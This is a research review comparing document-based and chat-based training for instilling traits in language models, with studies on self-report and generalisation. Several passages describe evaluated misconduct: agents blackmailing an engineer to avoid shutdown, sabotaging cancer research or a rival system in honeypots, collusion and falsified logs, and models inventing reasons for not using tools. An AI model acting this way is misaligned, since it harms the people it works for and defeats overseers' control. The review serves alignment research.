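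Training on the synthetic chats, which contained no tool calls, sometimes made the model worse at using tools. This could distort behavioural tests such as ODCV, because a model that can't use a tool may invent a reason for not using it, and a grader could mistake that for a principled refusal. Mixing in ordinary chat data helped to prevent this. Scores on the team's coding and general chat checks mostly didn't change, so lost skills probably don't account for the main results.

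It is also unclear why the models could state the traits before they acted on them. The early and later midtrained models were trained on different documents, so comparing them doesn't show how a single model changes during training. For the data that eventually worked, the team specified three things before generating each document: the trait, what Gemini would do because of it, and how the text would make the connection clear, for instance by quoting Gemini's explanation. The team believes this planning helped but did not test it separately from other changes. If so, the early documents may have taught the model what the traits were without connecting them to particular actions.

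### Recall and blackmail in Claude models

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained experimental models on different mixtures and amounts of documents about Claude's constitution, then on a small set of generic chats. Models that recalled more of the constitution also did better on open-ended questions about their beliefs and on the blackmail evaluation, in which a model acting as an agent can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The correlation was high, and the researchers took it as evidence that the models were doing more than memorising the text.

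The amount of training could explain much of this correlation. The blackmail rate kept falling as the researchers added documents, up to 350 million tokens, and training on one large document set reduced it from over 60% to 25%. If adding documents also improves recall, recall will rise as blackmail falls, even if neither affects the other. A stricter test would compare models trained on the same number of tokens and check whether those with better recall still blackmail less often.

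Recall and stated beliefs also diverged later in training. Reinforcement learning improved the models' recall of what the constitution contains but did not raise their scores for expressing its views on the open-ended questions. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why.

The gap between the model's answers to "what do you think" and "what does Claude think" supports the same conclusion. Kutasov and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the model has not fully attached to the Claude persona. The gap remained after they added chats in which the assistant gave high-quality answers in line with the constitution, and they found it even in Claude Opus 4.5, a released model. Asking only what Claude thinks would therefore mislead a researcher about the views the model gives as its own.

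Names can also affect behavior. In a test where an AI has the chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude. This model had not gone through the constitution experiments, so the result doesn't explain the gap in stated beliefs, but it suggests a trait attached to a named character may be weaker when the prompt uses another name.

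### Do the two laboratories disagree?

Both results can be true, because the laboratories compared different sets of models. Anthropic's correlation is among models that all trained on documents, whereas Google DeepMind compared document training with chat training. Invented figures for Calder's deference show how the two findings fit together:

| Training | Recalls that Calder defers | Gives way to users who are wrong |
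|---|---|---|
| Few documents | 30% | 20% |
| More documents | 60% | 35% |
| Many documents | 90% | 50% |
| Chats only | 20% | 60% |

Recall perfectly predicts behaviour among the document-trained models, but the chat-trained model has the lowest recall and gives way most often. Recall can therefore help a developer choose between two sets of documents, but may be useless for choosing between documents and chats.

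The early Gemini models recalled the traits but didn't reliably act on them. They may have been at a stage where recall had improved but behaviour hadn't yet changed. The laboratories also measured recall differently, since one asked about the contents of a constitution and the other about good principles for LLMs. To settle the matter, researchers would need to ask both kinds of question, and run the same behavioural tests, after several different amounts of document training.

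Training on a large amount of text doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes midtraining a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens, close to the largest amount used at Anthropic. The documents came from earlier work by Tice and colleagues and showed AIs choosing an aligned action over a misaligned one. A second model was trained on documents in which AIs chose the misaligned action, and a third skipped midtraining. All three then had the same reasoning training and no safety training.

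On multiple-choice questions about such scenarios, the models ranked as expected, with the one trained on good examples first and the one trained on bad examples last. The differences were smaller on questions from a textbook, which were less like the training documents. In most of the chat tests, the models trained on good and bad examples scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model without midtraining. Blackmail was an exception: the model trained on good examples behaved better. Averaged over the agentic tests, the three models did not differ significantly.

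In OpenAI's experiment, an effect appeared when the model chose between fixed answers but largely disappeared when it had to act. The result may be weaker than Anthropic's partly because OpenAI's documents were about various fictional AIs, while Anthropic's were largely about Claude. But OpenAI also used a different model and later training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

### From demonstrations to self-description

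Demonstrations can also teach a model to describe itself, even though the training text contains no such description. In the best-known study, *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices and then asked them to describe their attitude to risk. The models called themselves risk-seeking, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a model trained on examples of insecure code could also state that its code was insecure.

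Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these experiments with open models. They also used a third task from the original work, a game in which the assistant tries to get the user to say a secret word without saying it first. Each model trained with a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour, with a full adapter and with a minimal one in a single layer:

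| Trained behaviour | Model | Full adapter | Minimal adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | 82% | 85% |
| Eliciting the word "ring" | Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 66% |
| Eliciting the word "spring" | Gemma-2-27B | 68% | 56% |

Many of the questions were very direct, such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?", so a model might give the same answers without the training. Another experiment provides a rough baseline for how often this happens. The researchers extracted the change that training had made to a model's internal activations and added it to an untrained model as a single fixed vector. The vector from the matching task produced about as many correct self-descriptions as training had. When they swapped the vectors for risk and insecure code, only 10% to 22% of answers counted as correct, so the questions alone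 don't explain the high scores.

Whether such a vector is evidence of self-knowledge is open to dispute. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* treats a similar result as a sign that models have some introspective access to their tendencies. A simpler explanation is that the vector makes the model favour risk everywhere, including when it chooses a word to describe itself. The self-description would then be accurate because the vector causes both it and the behaviour, and the model would not need to examine its behaviour.

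Neither explanation attributes the result to general talk about AI assistants, and another experiment makes that reading even harder to defend. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also summarises work by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions by giving randomly chosen weights to different attributes. The models could then report these weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and because the weights were random, the models could not have learned them from text about assistants.

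Broad questions get much poorer answers. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to show hundreds of narrow behaviours, such as introducing errors only when asked to fix spelling. The starting model generated most of the training examples by acting on a description in its prompt. When asked general questions, such as whether they had any unusual characteristics, Qwen3 models of every size described the behaviour in fewer than 10% of their answers.

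They then trained a single additional adapter on many of these models to make each one describe its known behaviour. On behaviours left out of that training, the adapter produced correct descriptions 37.7% of the time in the smallest Qwen3 model and 77.3% in the largest. So demonstration training can leave information about a trait in the weights that an ordinary question doesn't bring out. This is a reason for caution about AuditBench's low confession rate for transcript-trained models, and about any format comparison that relies on one kind of question.

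### Can reactions teach a belief?

In the experiments on risk and code, the demonstrations showed the same behaviour that the models were asked about. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether less direct examples could also affect how a model describes itself. They used six beliefs from cognitive therapy, in three opposed pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, as someone who held that belief. Words that named a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions.

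The researchers trained ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on one belief at a time, using about 340 replies per belief. They then tested the models with a clinician-written questionnaire that offers six possible replies to each situation, one for each belief. They counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice. On the kinds of question left out of training, models chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training, when the rate was 16.7%. For outright statements about the self, the rise was 19 to 32 points. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not have this effect.

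The beliefs also affected some behaviour. The researchers added an "I don't know" option to factual multiple-choice questions. On questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained on the "incapable" reactions chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as those trained on the "capable" ones. Models trained on "worthless" reactions were less likely to state a need of their own. Both predicted effects appeared in all five sets of trained models. Several other behaviours changed with any negative belief, but conformity to a user's wrong answer did not change. The behavioural tests compared the probabilities of prepared answers, so they don't show what the models would have written.

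Wu and colleagues also presented the same sentences in four ways, which comes closer to the question of format. The figures are the increase in choosing the trained belief on untrained kinds of question:

| Presentation of the same reactions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 points | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Thoughts attributed to a man called Sam | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
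| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Replies had the largest effect in every model, but even the worksheet had more than half that effect. First-person wording can't explain the replies' advantage, because the thought record was in the first person and did worse than the report about Sam. All four versions contained the reactions themselves, and none simply stated that the model believed it was incapable, so the experiment doesn't compare demonstrations with a plain description of the trait.

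Two other results make it doubtful that the models had acquired a belief specifically about themselves. After training, their judgements changed by similar amounts for themselves, Sam and a person absent from the training data. When the researchers subtracted the score each reply received after the neutral prompt "Say something", the effect in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 22.0 to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Much of the effect in that model was a preference for certain sentences whatever the situation.

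Standard self-report scales for self-esteem, loneliness and self-efficacy also did not clearly separate the beliefs. Scores moved in a positive or negative direction, but in Llama-3.1-8B none of the three pairs had its largest effect on the matching scale. A researcher who relied on these scales could have missed the difference between "incapable" and "worthless" found in the behavioural tests.

Finally, the researchers put the belief in the prompt of untrained models, which reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. A description in the prompt can therefore change these behaviours. The effect of training on documents that contain the description remains untested.

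### Answers that would fit any assistant

The most demanding study of self-report concerns models without an implanted trait. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, on nine behavioural evaluations. One evaluation, on deference, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They measured this rate separately for each academic subject, asked the model to predict the rates, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A model that ordered the subjects perfectly would have a correlation near 1, and one that gave the same prediction for every subject scored zero.

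Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give way 0% of the time in every subject. The rates measured in other models were a better guide, with a correlation of 0.37. The averages over all nine evaluations were similar in character:

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
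| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Seeing the test questions improved models' predictions of their own behaviour, but addressing them as "you" did not. Their predictions about themselves correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27). Asking about "you" mainly biased the predictions in the model's favour. For harmful behaviours, models predicted rates about 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

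On some of the evaluations, such as the one on academic ability, assistants behave so similarly that there is little for a model to know about itself. But on two tests of agents following policies, most of the measurable variation was specific to each model, and self-reports still had correlations of only 0.01 and 0.08 with behavior. Frontier models did not do significantly better than smaller ones, although the data can't rule out a small improvement.

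These results don't contradict the experiments with risk-seeking models. Blandfort and Pawar mainly measured whether a model's self-reports matched the differences in its behavior between subjects. They used a correlation, which ignores the overall level of the behavior, so a model that correctly reported giving way 60% of the time in every subject would score zero. Trait training mostly aims to change the overall level, which may be easier for a model to report.

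Their findings do require a further control in any comparison of formats. Each model should answer the same questions about itself and about AI assistants in general, both before and after training. If $R_{\text{you}}$ is the rate it predicts for itself and $R_{\text{AI}}$ the rate it predicts for assistants in general, the change specific to itself is

$$D = (R_{\text{you}} - R_{\text{AI}})_{\text{after}} - (R_{\text{you}} - R_{\text{AI}})_{\text{before}}.$$

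Suppose that before training, Calder predicts that it gives way to mistaken users 5% of the time and that assistants in general do so 20% of the time. After document training, the predictions are 60% and 55%. Calder's prediction for itself has risen by 55 points, but $D$ is only 20 because its prediction for assistants in general has also risen, by 35 points. Google DeepMind's knowledge test could not make this distinction because its questions were about LLMs in general.

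Even a large $D$ could come from recalling documents that name Calder. To check, a researcher can ask the description-trained and demonstration-trained models how often they give way on geography, tax and medicine, then compare each model's answers with the measured behaviour of both. If the description-trained model's answers match the other model's behaviour as well as its own, they reflect the description that both datasets share rather than anything particular to that model.

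Training a model to predict its own behaviour may not reliably improve these answers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that, in earlier work by Binder and colleagues, models predicted their own responses better than other models could, even when the other models had trained on the true answers. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve self-prediction in three families of open models. Some of the improvement carried over to new tasks, but the gains did not consistently look like introspection. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the training also changed that behaviour, so the models partly described how they had behaved before the training. Description training carries the same risk, because the model may keep giving answers it learned from the documents after later chat training or reinforcement learning has changed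 its behaviour.

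## Which training carries over to unfamiliar situations?

Developers can write training examples for only a small part of the situations an assistant will encounter. In the rest, the model has to generalize the trait from its training text. Researchers test this with held-out scenarios, which are kinds of situations they left out of the training data.

### Degrees of unfamiliarity

Suppose the training chats show Calder giving way about rivers. A test can depart from them in at least five ways:

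| What is new | Example test of Calder's deference |
|---|---|
| Wording | A user disputes an answer about a river in phrases the chats never used |
| Topic | A user insists that a lease needs no signature |
| Answer format | Calder has to enter on a form how sure it is of an answer the user has disputed |
| Tool use | A user who misremembers a price asks Calder to change an invoice |
| Conflict with a goal | Calder has instructions to keep the accounts accurate, and the user insists on a false figure |

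The list runs roughly from easy to hard, but one test can be new in several ways. In an agentic misalignment evaluation, a model trained on ordinary chats faces tools, a new topic and a threat to its goal at once. If the trait doesn't appear, researchers can't tell which change was responsible. Chat training generally helped more than midtraining in Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Flash, but those tests had the same drawback.

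How unfamiliar a test is also depends on the arm. A multiple-choice question about whether an assistant should keep or withdraw a disputed answer is close to the news item about Calder but far from the Danube chat. The reverse is true of a test in which a user disputes the length of the Rhine. One arm may have had more practice for any given test, so a higher score may reflect only that practice. In OpenAI's midtraining study, for example, the models differed most clearly on a set of questions that were the starting point for the training articles. A fair comparison needs tests close to each arm's data and tests far from both.

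The answer also depends on whether "carrying over" means that a model keeps most of a behavior in unfamiliar situations or that it shows the behavior often there. Suppose a document-trained Calder defers in 50% of familiar cases and 45% of unfamiliar ones, while a chat-trained Calder defers in 90% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones. The document-trained model keeps nine tenths of its deference and the chat-trained model keeps two thirds. But the chat-trained model still defers more often in unfamiliar cases, which is what its users would notice.

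### The same demonstrations after different documents

The Danube chat fits many rules, and documents can indicate which one the developer intends. *Model spec midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a method that trains a model first on documents about its developer's specification and then on demonstrations.

One of their experiments used preferences among cheeses. Every model trained on the same demonstrations of these preferences and only the documents differed, so the differences in what the models generalised from the demonstrations came from the documents. Baines and colleagues later used the same design in their fictional shipping trade, with 8,192 demonstrations in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. When the two criteria pointed to different crews, a model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and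 a model trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

In these experiments, the chats teach the model what to do, and the documents influence which of several possible traits it learns from that behavior. From the chats alone, a developer could not have predicted how either shipping model would generalize. The experiments don't test documents against demonstrations.

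Li and colleagues also tried the method on agentic misalignment. They trained models on documents only, on demonstrations only and on both, and added a rival method whose demonstrations included the assistant's reasoning. The figures are rates of misconduct:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

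The combination outperformed the demonstrations with reasoning on both models, by 43 percentage points on one and 7 on the other. Qwen3-32B can reason at length before it answers, which may be why it gained so much from demonstrations that include reasoning. Two models are too few to establish that explanation, but the results do show that the value of adding documents depends heavily on the model and on the kind of demonstrations a developer would otherwise use.

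The combined arm also had an extra stage of training, and the figures above include no control trained on unrelated documents before the same demonstrations. Baines and colleagues included such a control, so their experiment is stronger evidence that the documents' content matters, even though it was smaller and more artificial.

### What does the saving in demonstrations cost?

Li and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. They claim that midtraining reduces the demonstrations a model needs by a factor of 10 to 60. That factor doesn't account for the additional training on documents.

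Counting only demonstrations leaves out the documents, which contain 41 million tokens. Suppose a demonstration averages 1,000 tokens. If 1,250 demonstrations after the documents work as well as 75,000 without them, the number of demonstrations falls 60-fold, but total tokens fall by less than half, from 75 million to 42.25 million. If the 1,250 replace only 12,500, the number of demonstrations falls tenfold, but total tokens rise from 12.5 million to 42.25 million. On this assumption, the documents reduce total tokens only when they replace more than 41,000 demonstrations.

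Token counts may be the wrong measure of cost for some developers. Demonstrations that experts have to check can cost far more per token than documents a model writes unaided, and one set of documents might support several rounds of chat training. In those cases the claimed factor is closer to the real saving, but it greatly overstates the saving for a developer who generates both kinds of text automatically and pays mainly for computing time.

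### Documents with no demonstrations to follow

OpenAI's study trained models on documents about AIs that behaved well or badly, without matching demonstrations. The documents clearly affected the models' answers to closely related questions but made no overall difference to how the models behaved as agents.

Results vary more from test to test than the averages suggest. One of the seven chat tests presented difficult trade-offs in twelve fields, such as health and law, and scored concern for people's long-term well-being. The model trained on bad examples did better on this test than the model trained on good ones. Among the agentic tests, the model trained on good examples did best on one about collusion between agents and one about falsified logs, but worst on one about checking a long document. A researcher who ran only two or three of these tests could have reached very different conclusions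 depending on which ones they chose.

Even the model midtrained on bad examples did no worse in chat than the model that skipped midtraining. OpenAI suggests that any text about AI misconduct may make the subject more salient, whether the AI in the story behaves well or badly. An equally simple explanation is that more training of any kind helped, since the comparison model missed a whole stage. Midtraining another model on unrelated documents would distinguish between the two explanations. On the chat and agentic tests, further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the choice of documents.

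None of the models was trained on demonstrations of the trait, so the study can't show which format carries over better. It does show that many documents may do little on their own. This isn't always true, since Kutasov and colleagues cut blackmail substantially with documents about Claude and only a small set of generic chats. Blackmail was also the chat test on which OpenAI's good examples beat its bad ones, so the two laboratories' results may differ less than their headlines do.

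### Can one described trait bring out another?

If documents need demonstrations to take effect, a developer might still be able to describe a whole persona, demonstrate only a few of its traits, and have the model pick up the rest. Experiments by Hahm and colleagues on Ducky and two other invented characters partly support this. After training on the documents, a model that learned one of a character's two behaviours from chats often showed the other as well.

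The effect can pass through a chain of descriptions. The character Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Hahm and colleagues added 1,000 documents in which anyone who loves acacias has Gumi, a city in South Korea, as a favourite city. These documents mentioned neither owls nor Acaciawl. They then trained the model on chats in which the assistant named the owl as its favourite animal. When asked about cities, the model chose Gumi every time. The equivalent chains for the other two characters worked in 71% and 64% of responses. In Ducky's case, the chats taught the model only to explain science like a rubber duck, and it then recommended whisky as a birthday present for classmates.

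A language model checked all 8,098 documents and found none that attributed both ends of a chain to the same character. The trained model must therefore have combined information from separate documents, which GPT-3 did poorly in the earlier chatbot experiments, although the tasks are too different to compare the figures. This makes it unlikely that the second behaviour is just a phrase the trained model saw next to the first.

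The documents made the inference unusually easy for the model, though. The instructions for writing about Acaciawl made each preference a sign of the other and specified that anyone who prefers a different animal prefers a different tree. So when training on cats or eagles failed to produce a love of acacias, the model was behaving as the documents implied, and the failure isn't independent evidence that it had identified a character. Documents about a realistic persona would seldom make honesty a sign of, say, brevity. The Ducky result is better evidence for the shortcut, because the effect appeared even though its instructions had no such explicit rules.

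Hahm and colleagues also reversed the experiment, demonstrating the behaviour they had previously left untrained:

| Character | Behaviour in the chats | Other behaviour | Rate of the other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Prefers acacias | Prefers owls | 100% |
| Quanquer | Wants to subjugate humanity | Prefers quantum research | 97% |
| Ducky | Discourages human friendships | Explains science like a rubber duck | 0% |

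They suggest that Ducky scored zero because the training replies discouraged friendships in an ordinary voice, so each one also demonstrated *not* talking like a rubber duck. A reply about trees, by contrast, gives no evidence about a favourite animal. If this is right, the shortcut is risky for traits of style, such as warmth or brevity, because their absence is visible in every line of a transcript. A developer would have to keep those traits in all the demonstrations, including those written for some other purpose.

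Another experiment suggests that the behaviours are already linked inside the model, without further training. The researchers found the direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to one behaviour and shifted the document-trained model's activations along it. The other behaviour then appeared in as many as 60% to 90% of responses, depending on the character, but in none from a model without the document training. The rate still reached 60% to 80% after the researchers removed any overlap with the other behaviour's own direction. These are the best results from many settings, each tested with only ten responses, so the exact rates mean little.

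All of these tests used fairly direct questions in a chat. They changed the topic but not the answer format, and they didn't extend to tool use. They also tested vivid quirks, and rules of conduct seem to carry over less readily. When Baines and colleagues described seven clauses of their charter but demonstrated only five, compliance with the other two was 53% in one model and 37% in another, up from 19% and 26% in controls trained on unrelated text and the same demonstrations.

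### A measured dislike of risk

Researchers can also use a description to supervise training without including it in the training text. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with training on worked answers. They trained agents to be risk-averse about their own resources. This trait is of interest in AI safety because a risk-averse agent might choose modest, certain pay for cooperating with people over a small chance of seizing far more.

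They wanted a particular degree of caution. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion values a change of $x$ dollars in its wealth by the utility function $u$, and treats a gamble $X$ as worth its certainty equivalent, $\mathrm{CE}(X)$:

$$u(x) = -e^{-\alpha x}, \qquad \mathrm{CE}(X) = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\alpha X}\right].$$

The certainty equivalent is the sure payment that the agent likes exactly as much as the gamble. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.01 per dollar. For an even chance of \$100 or nothing,

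$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-0.01X}\right] = 0.5e^{-1} + 0.5 \approx 0.684, \qquad \mathrm{CE} = -100\ln 0.684 \approx \$38.$$

The agent should take a sure \$39 over the gamble, but prefer the gamble to a sure \$37. A risk-neutral agent would want at least \$50 to give up the gamble. Increasing an already large prize adds very little value for the agent, and an even chance of a prize of any size is never worth more than $100\ln 2$, or about \$69. The agent should still take some risks. A 75% chance of \$600 is worth about \$138 to it, so it should choose that chance over a sure \$5.

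The researchers wrote this disposition into a short constitution of first-person statements. For training, a model answered everyday questions about uncertain decisions, such as whether to leave a stable job for a better-paid but less secure one. A frozen copy of the same model, with the constitution in its prompt, then scored every token of the answer. For each token $y_t$ in an answer to question $x$, given the constitution $c$, the training signal was

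$$r_t = \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}).$$

If the student gives a token a higher probability than the teacher does, $r_t$ is positive and training makes the token less likely. If $r_t$ is negative, training makes it more likely. Over many answers, the student comes to write as though the constitution were in its prompt.

This is a form of context distillation in which the student writes the answers itself. The student never trains on the constitution, and the teacher is instructed not to disclose its traits. The study therefore compares broad practice, graded against a description, with narrow practice on correct answers, rather than documents with chats.

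The comparison models trained on menus of gambles with stated probabilities. One learned from 1,000 worked answers. Another also learned from 1,000, but 300 of them answered questions where two or more options were equally good (tie-training). A third learned from 600 pairs of answers to prefer the risk-averse answer in each pair. All three trained on low stakes, and the main tests used the same menu format with higher stakes. The character-trained models' training included no such menus.

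### Old and new formats give opposite results

For each of four models, the researchers trained students on 12 versions of the constitution and kept the student that did best on the menus. They then retested that student and the rivals, changing one feature of the task at a time. The table shows the share of choices that fit the target level of risk aversion. The changed-format figures are averages of four tests, and the best rival can differ between columns.

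| Model | Menus: character training | Menus: best rival | Changed formats: character training | Changed formats: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54% | 69% | 90% | 57% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 39% | 43% | 95% | 50% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 86% | 66% | 77% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 91% | 89% | 75% | 83% |

On the changed formats, character training led by a very wide margin on the two Qwen models, where every rival scored between 46% and 57%. On the two Gemma models, the best rival did better than the character-trained student. The order was reversed on the menus themselves, where character training led on Gemma and trailed on Qwen. Testing only one family of models would have led to a confident conclusion that depended on the family chosen.

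The separate tests help to explain the split. These are the results for the larger model of each family, with tie-training as the rival. The last test, in which the gamble is the right choice, does not enter the averages above:

| Changed feature | Qwen3.8-27B: character | Qwen3.8-27B: tie-trained | Gemma-4-31B: character | Gemma-4-31B: tie-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The decision is part of a longer piece of work | 97% | 57% | 100% | 97% |
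| The model acts through a tool | 100% | 59% | 100% | 99% |
| Words replace numerical probabilities | 97% | 83% | 100% | 91% |
| The model splits a budget freely | 86% | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| The gamble is the right choice | 98% | 81% | 0% | 100% |

In the last two tests, the character-trained Gemma model put nothing into the gamble on any budget question and turned down every favourable bet. Its perfect scores on the other three tests, where caution was correct, may therefore result more from refusing every gamble than from judgement. It did not refuse every gamble in the old format, where it chose correctly on 62% of a set of menus that penalised excessive caution, down from 82% before training. Its teacher, which had the constitution in its prompt, accepted all the favourable bets that the student turned down, so training had passed on the caution without all of its limits. The tie-trained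 Qwen model made the opposite mistake, usually staking the whole budget.

Whether a model worked out its answer seems to matter more than how it learned the trait. On the budget questions, the character-trained Qwen models typically wrote thousands of tokens, while the Qwen models trained on worked answers wrote nine. The character-trained Gemma-4-31B wrote two tokens, while the Gemma models trained on worked answers wrote about 700. The Qwen models trained on worked answers had learned to calculate in a separate reasoning channel, which the researchers switched off for these tests. This may have handicapped them badly, though Dhoot and colleagues don't attribute the split to it.

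The tests also differed in more than format. On the menus, every model had instructions to think briefly and return only the label of an option, but the changed formats came without those instructions. This could be why the Qwen students did so much better on supposedly harder tests, since their constitutions told the teacher to write out the calculation. Removing the menu also moved the test away from the rivals' training data and towards the students', whose practice questions included decisions about how to divide research money and computing time.

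### How unequal were the arms?

The two methods used almost the same number of distinct questions, 960 for character training and 1,000 for the worked answers, but differed in the amount of training. Character training used 24 to 31 million tokens of the students' own answers and 500 weight updates. Training on the worked answers took about 250 updates and used at most 16.4 million tokens, from four passes through 1,000 answers of up to 4,096 tokens each. The Gemma students had hardly changed after 2 million tokens and improved sharply later, so a smaller budget could have reversed some results.

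Character training also had 12 attempts at each model, while each rival had one. The researchers chose the best student by its score on the menus before they ran the changed formats, so luck on those later tests did not affect the choice. Still, the results come from the best of 12 students rather than a typical one. On Gemma-4-31B, the 12 students averaged about 69% on the menus, well below the chosen student's 91% and the tie-trained model's 89%.

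As a control, the researchers also trained students on a constitution for the curator of a small-town mineral collection, which says nothing about risk. The Gemma-4-12B student trained this way made the target choice on 22% of the menus, compared with 10% for the original model and 86% for the best risk-averse student. Most of the risk-averse student's gain therefore came from what its constitution said, rather than from training on just any constitution. The rival methods had no matching control, such as training on worked answers to unrelated problems.

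The winning student and the tie-trained version of Gemma-4-31B were almost equally risk-averse on the menus, so they can be roughly compared at equal strength, though the menu format was new only to the student. When the gambles were over computing time, the student scored 81% and the tie-trained model 54%. The student also accepted 99% of risk-averse statements as things it would say, while the tie-trained model accepted 53%, close to the original model's 51%. So the tie-trained model acted cautiously with money but didn't describe itself as cautious. The student described itself correctly but was far too cautious in some formats.

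Some apparent failures to generalise may be the result of a model following its description. The constitution limited the agent's caution to its own resources and required it to follow a user's preferences when handling the user's money. On gambles with a user's money, the character-trained Gemma-4-31B made the risk-averse choice 26% of the time, and the tie-trained model 81%. The benchmark counts the lower figure as worse transfer, but a model that had learned the whole constitution might well score that low. The evidence for this reading is weak, because the original model already scored 21% and the best student on Gemma-4-12B rose from 23% to 57%. Still, a description can limit where a trait applies, and tests of generalisation have to take those limits into account.

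Character training also changed a preference that the constitution never mentions. On Qwen3.8-27B, the model's rate of favouring immediate rewards rose from 33% to at least 68% with every version. It also rose to 53% with the mineral curator, so the training procedure probably caused part of the increase. On Gemma-4-31B, all 12 risk-averse versions raised the rate, but the curator did not.

### Saying what the agent is, or what it should do

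The researchers used the 12 constitutions to test the wording of a description. The constitutions varied in how many worked examples they included, whether they listed values of the utility function, and whether they were declarative or procedural. A declarative constitution begins "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control", while a procedural one begins "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control" and then describes how the agent weighs its options.

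Averaging the six versions of each kind gives these scores on the menus:

| Model | Original model | Procedural wording | Declarative wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 47% | 51% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 30% | 34% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 74% | 80% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 57% | 80% |

Declarative wording did better on every model, but by a large margin only on Gemma-4-31B. Adding worked examples to the constitution usually made things worse, especially on Gemma, even though the examples included both favourable and bad gambles. Dhoot and colleagues connect the advantage of declarative wording to the idea that training selects a character. "I am risk-averse" is evidence about who the assistant is, whereas a procedure applies to one kind of situation. Their texts don't differ that cleanly, though, because the declarative constitution also requires the agent to write out its calculations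 before choosing.

In one case, Qwen3.8-27B, the effect was much larger on self-description than on menu choices. Students of the declarative constitutions accepted 95% of the risk-averse statements on average, and students of the procedural ones accepted 66%, a difference of 29 points. Their menu choices differed by only 4 points.

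## Is it the format that matters, or the reasons it carries?

Description training often gives reasons for a trait as well as describing it. A reporter writing about Calder might add that it defers to users because Westmark wants them to make the final decision. In the Danube chat, Calder only withdraws its answer and apologises. If a model trained on such articles then defers in more situations than one trained on such chats, the added explanation could be responsible, and it might have worked just as well in Calder's own replies.

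Anthropic's training stories combine an action with the reasons for it. When Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to their other training documents, blackmail and other misconduct fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations with users. The researchers are unsure why the stories work, and say that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might be enough. Training another model on the same stories without the characters' inner reasoning would help show whether that reasoning matters.

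### Refusals with more and less reasoning

The evidence on reasons is better for chats. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts, which reduced its misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Claude had written the scenarios as honeypots, situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, an assistant that assesses damage to fishing boats is about to be tested against a rival system, and emails from staff suggest sabotaging the rival.

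A language model removed the transcripts in which the assistant did what it was being tempted to do. Selecting transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used in reinforcement learning worked even less well.

The researchers then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt, which they deleted before training. They tried separate instructions about honesty, deference, transparency and other values. The best instruction combined several of these, telling the assistant to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. Training on these responses reduced misconduct to about 3%.

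The assistant refuses the bait in both sets of transcripts, so refusal alone can't explain the difference. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the assistant's reasons matter more than its actions. These reasons are explanations in the visible response, since the training data contained no hidden reasoning.

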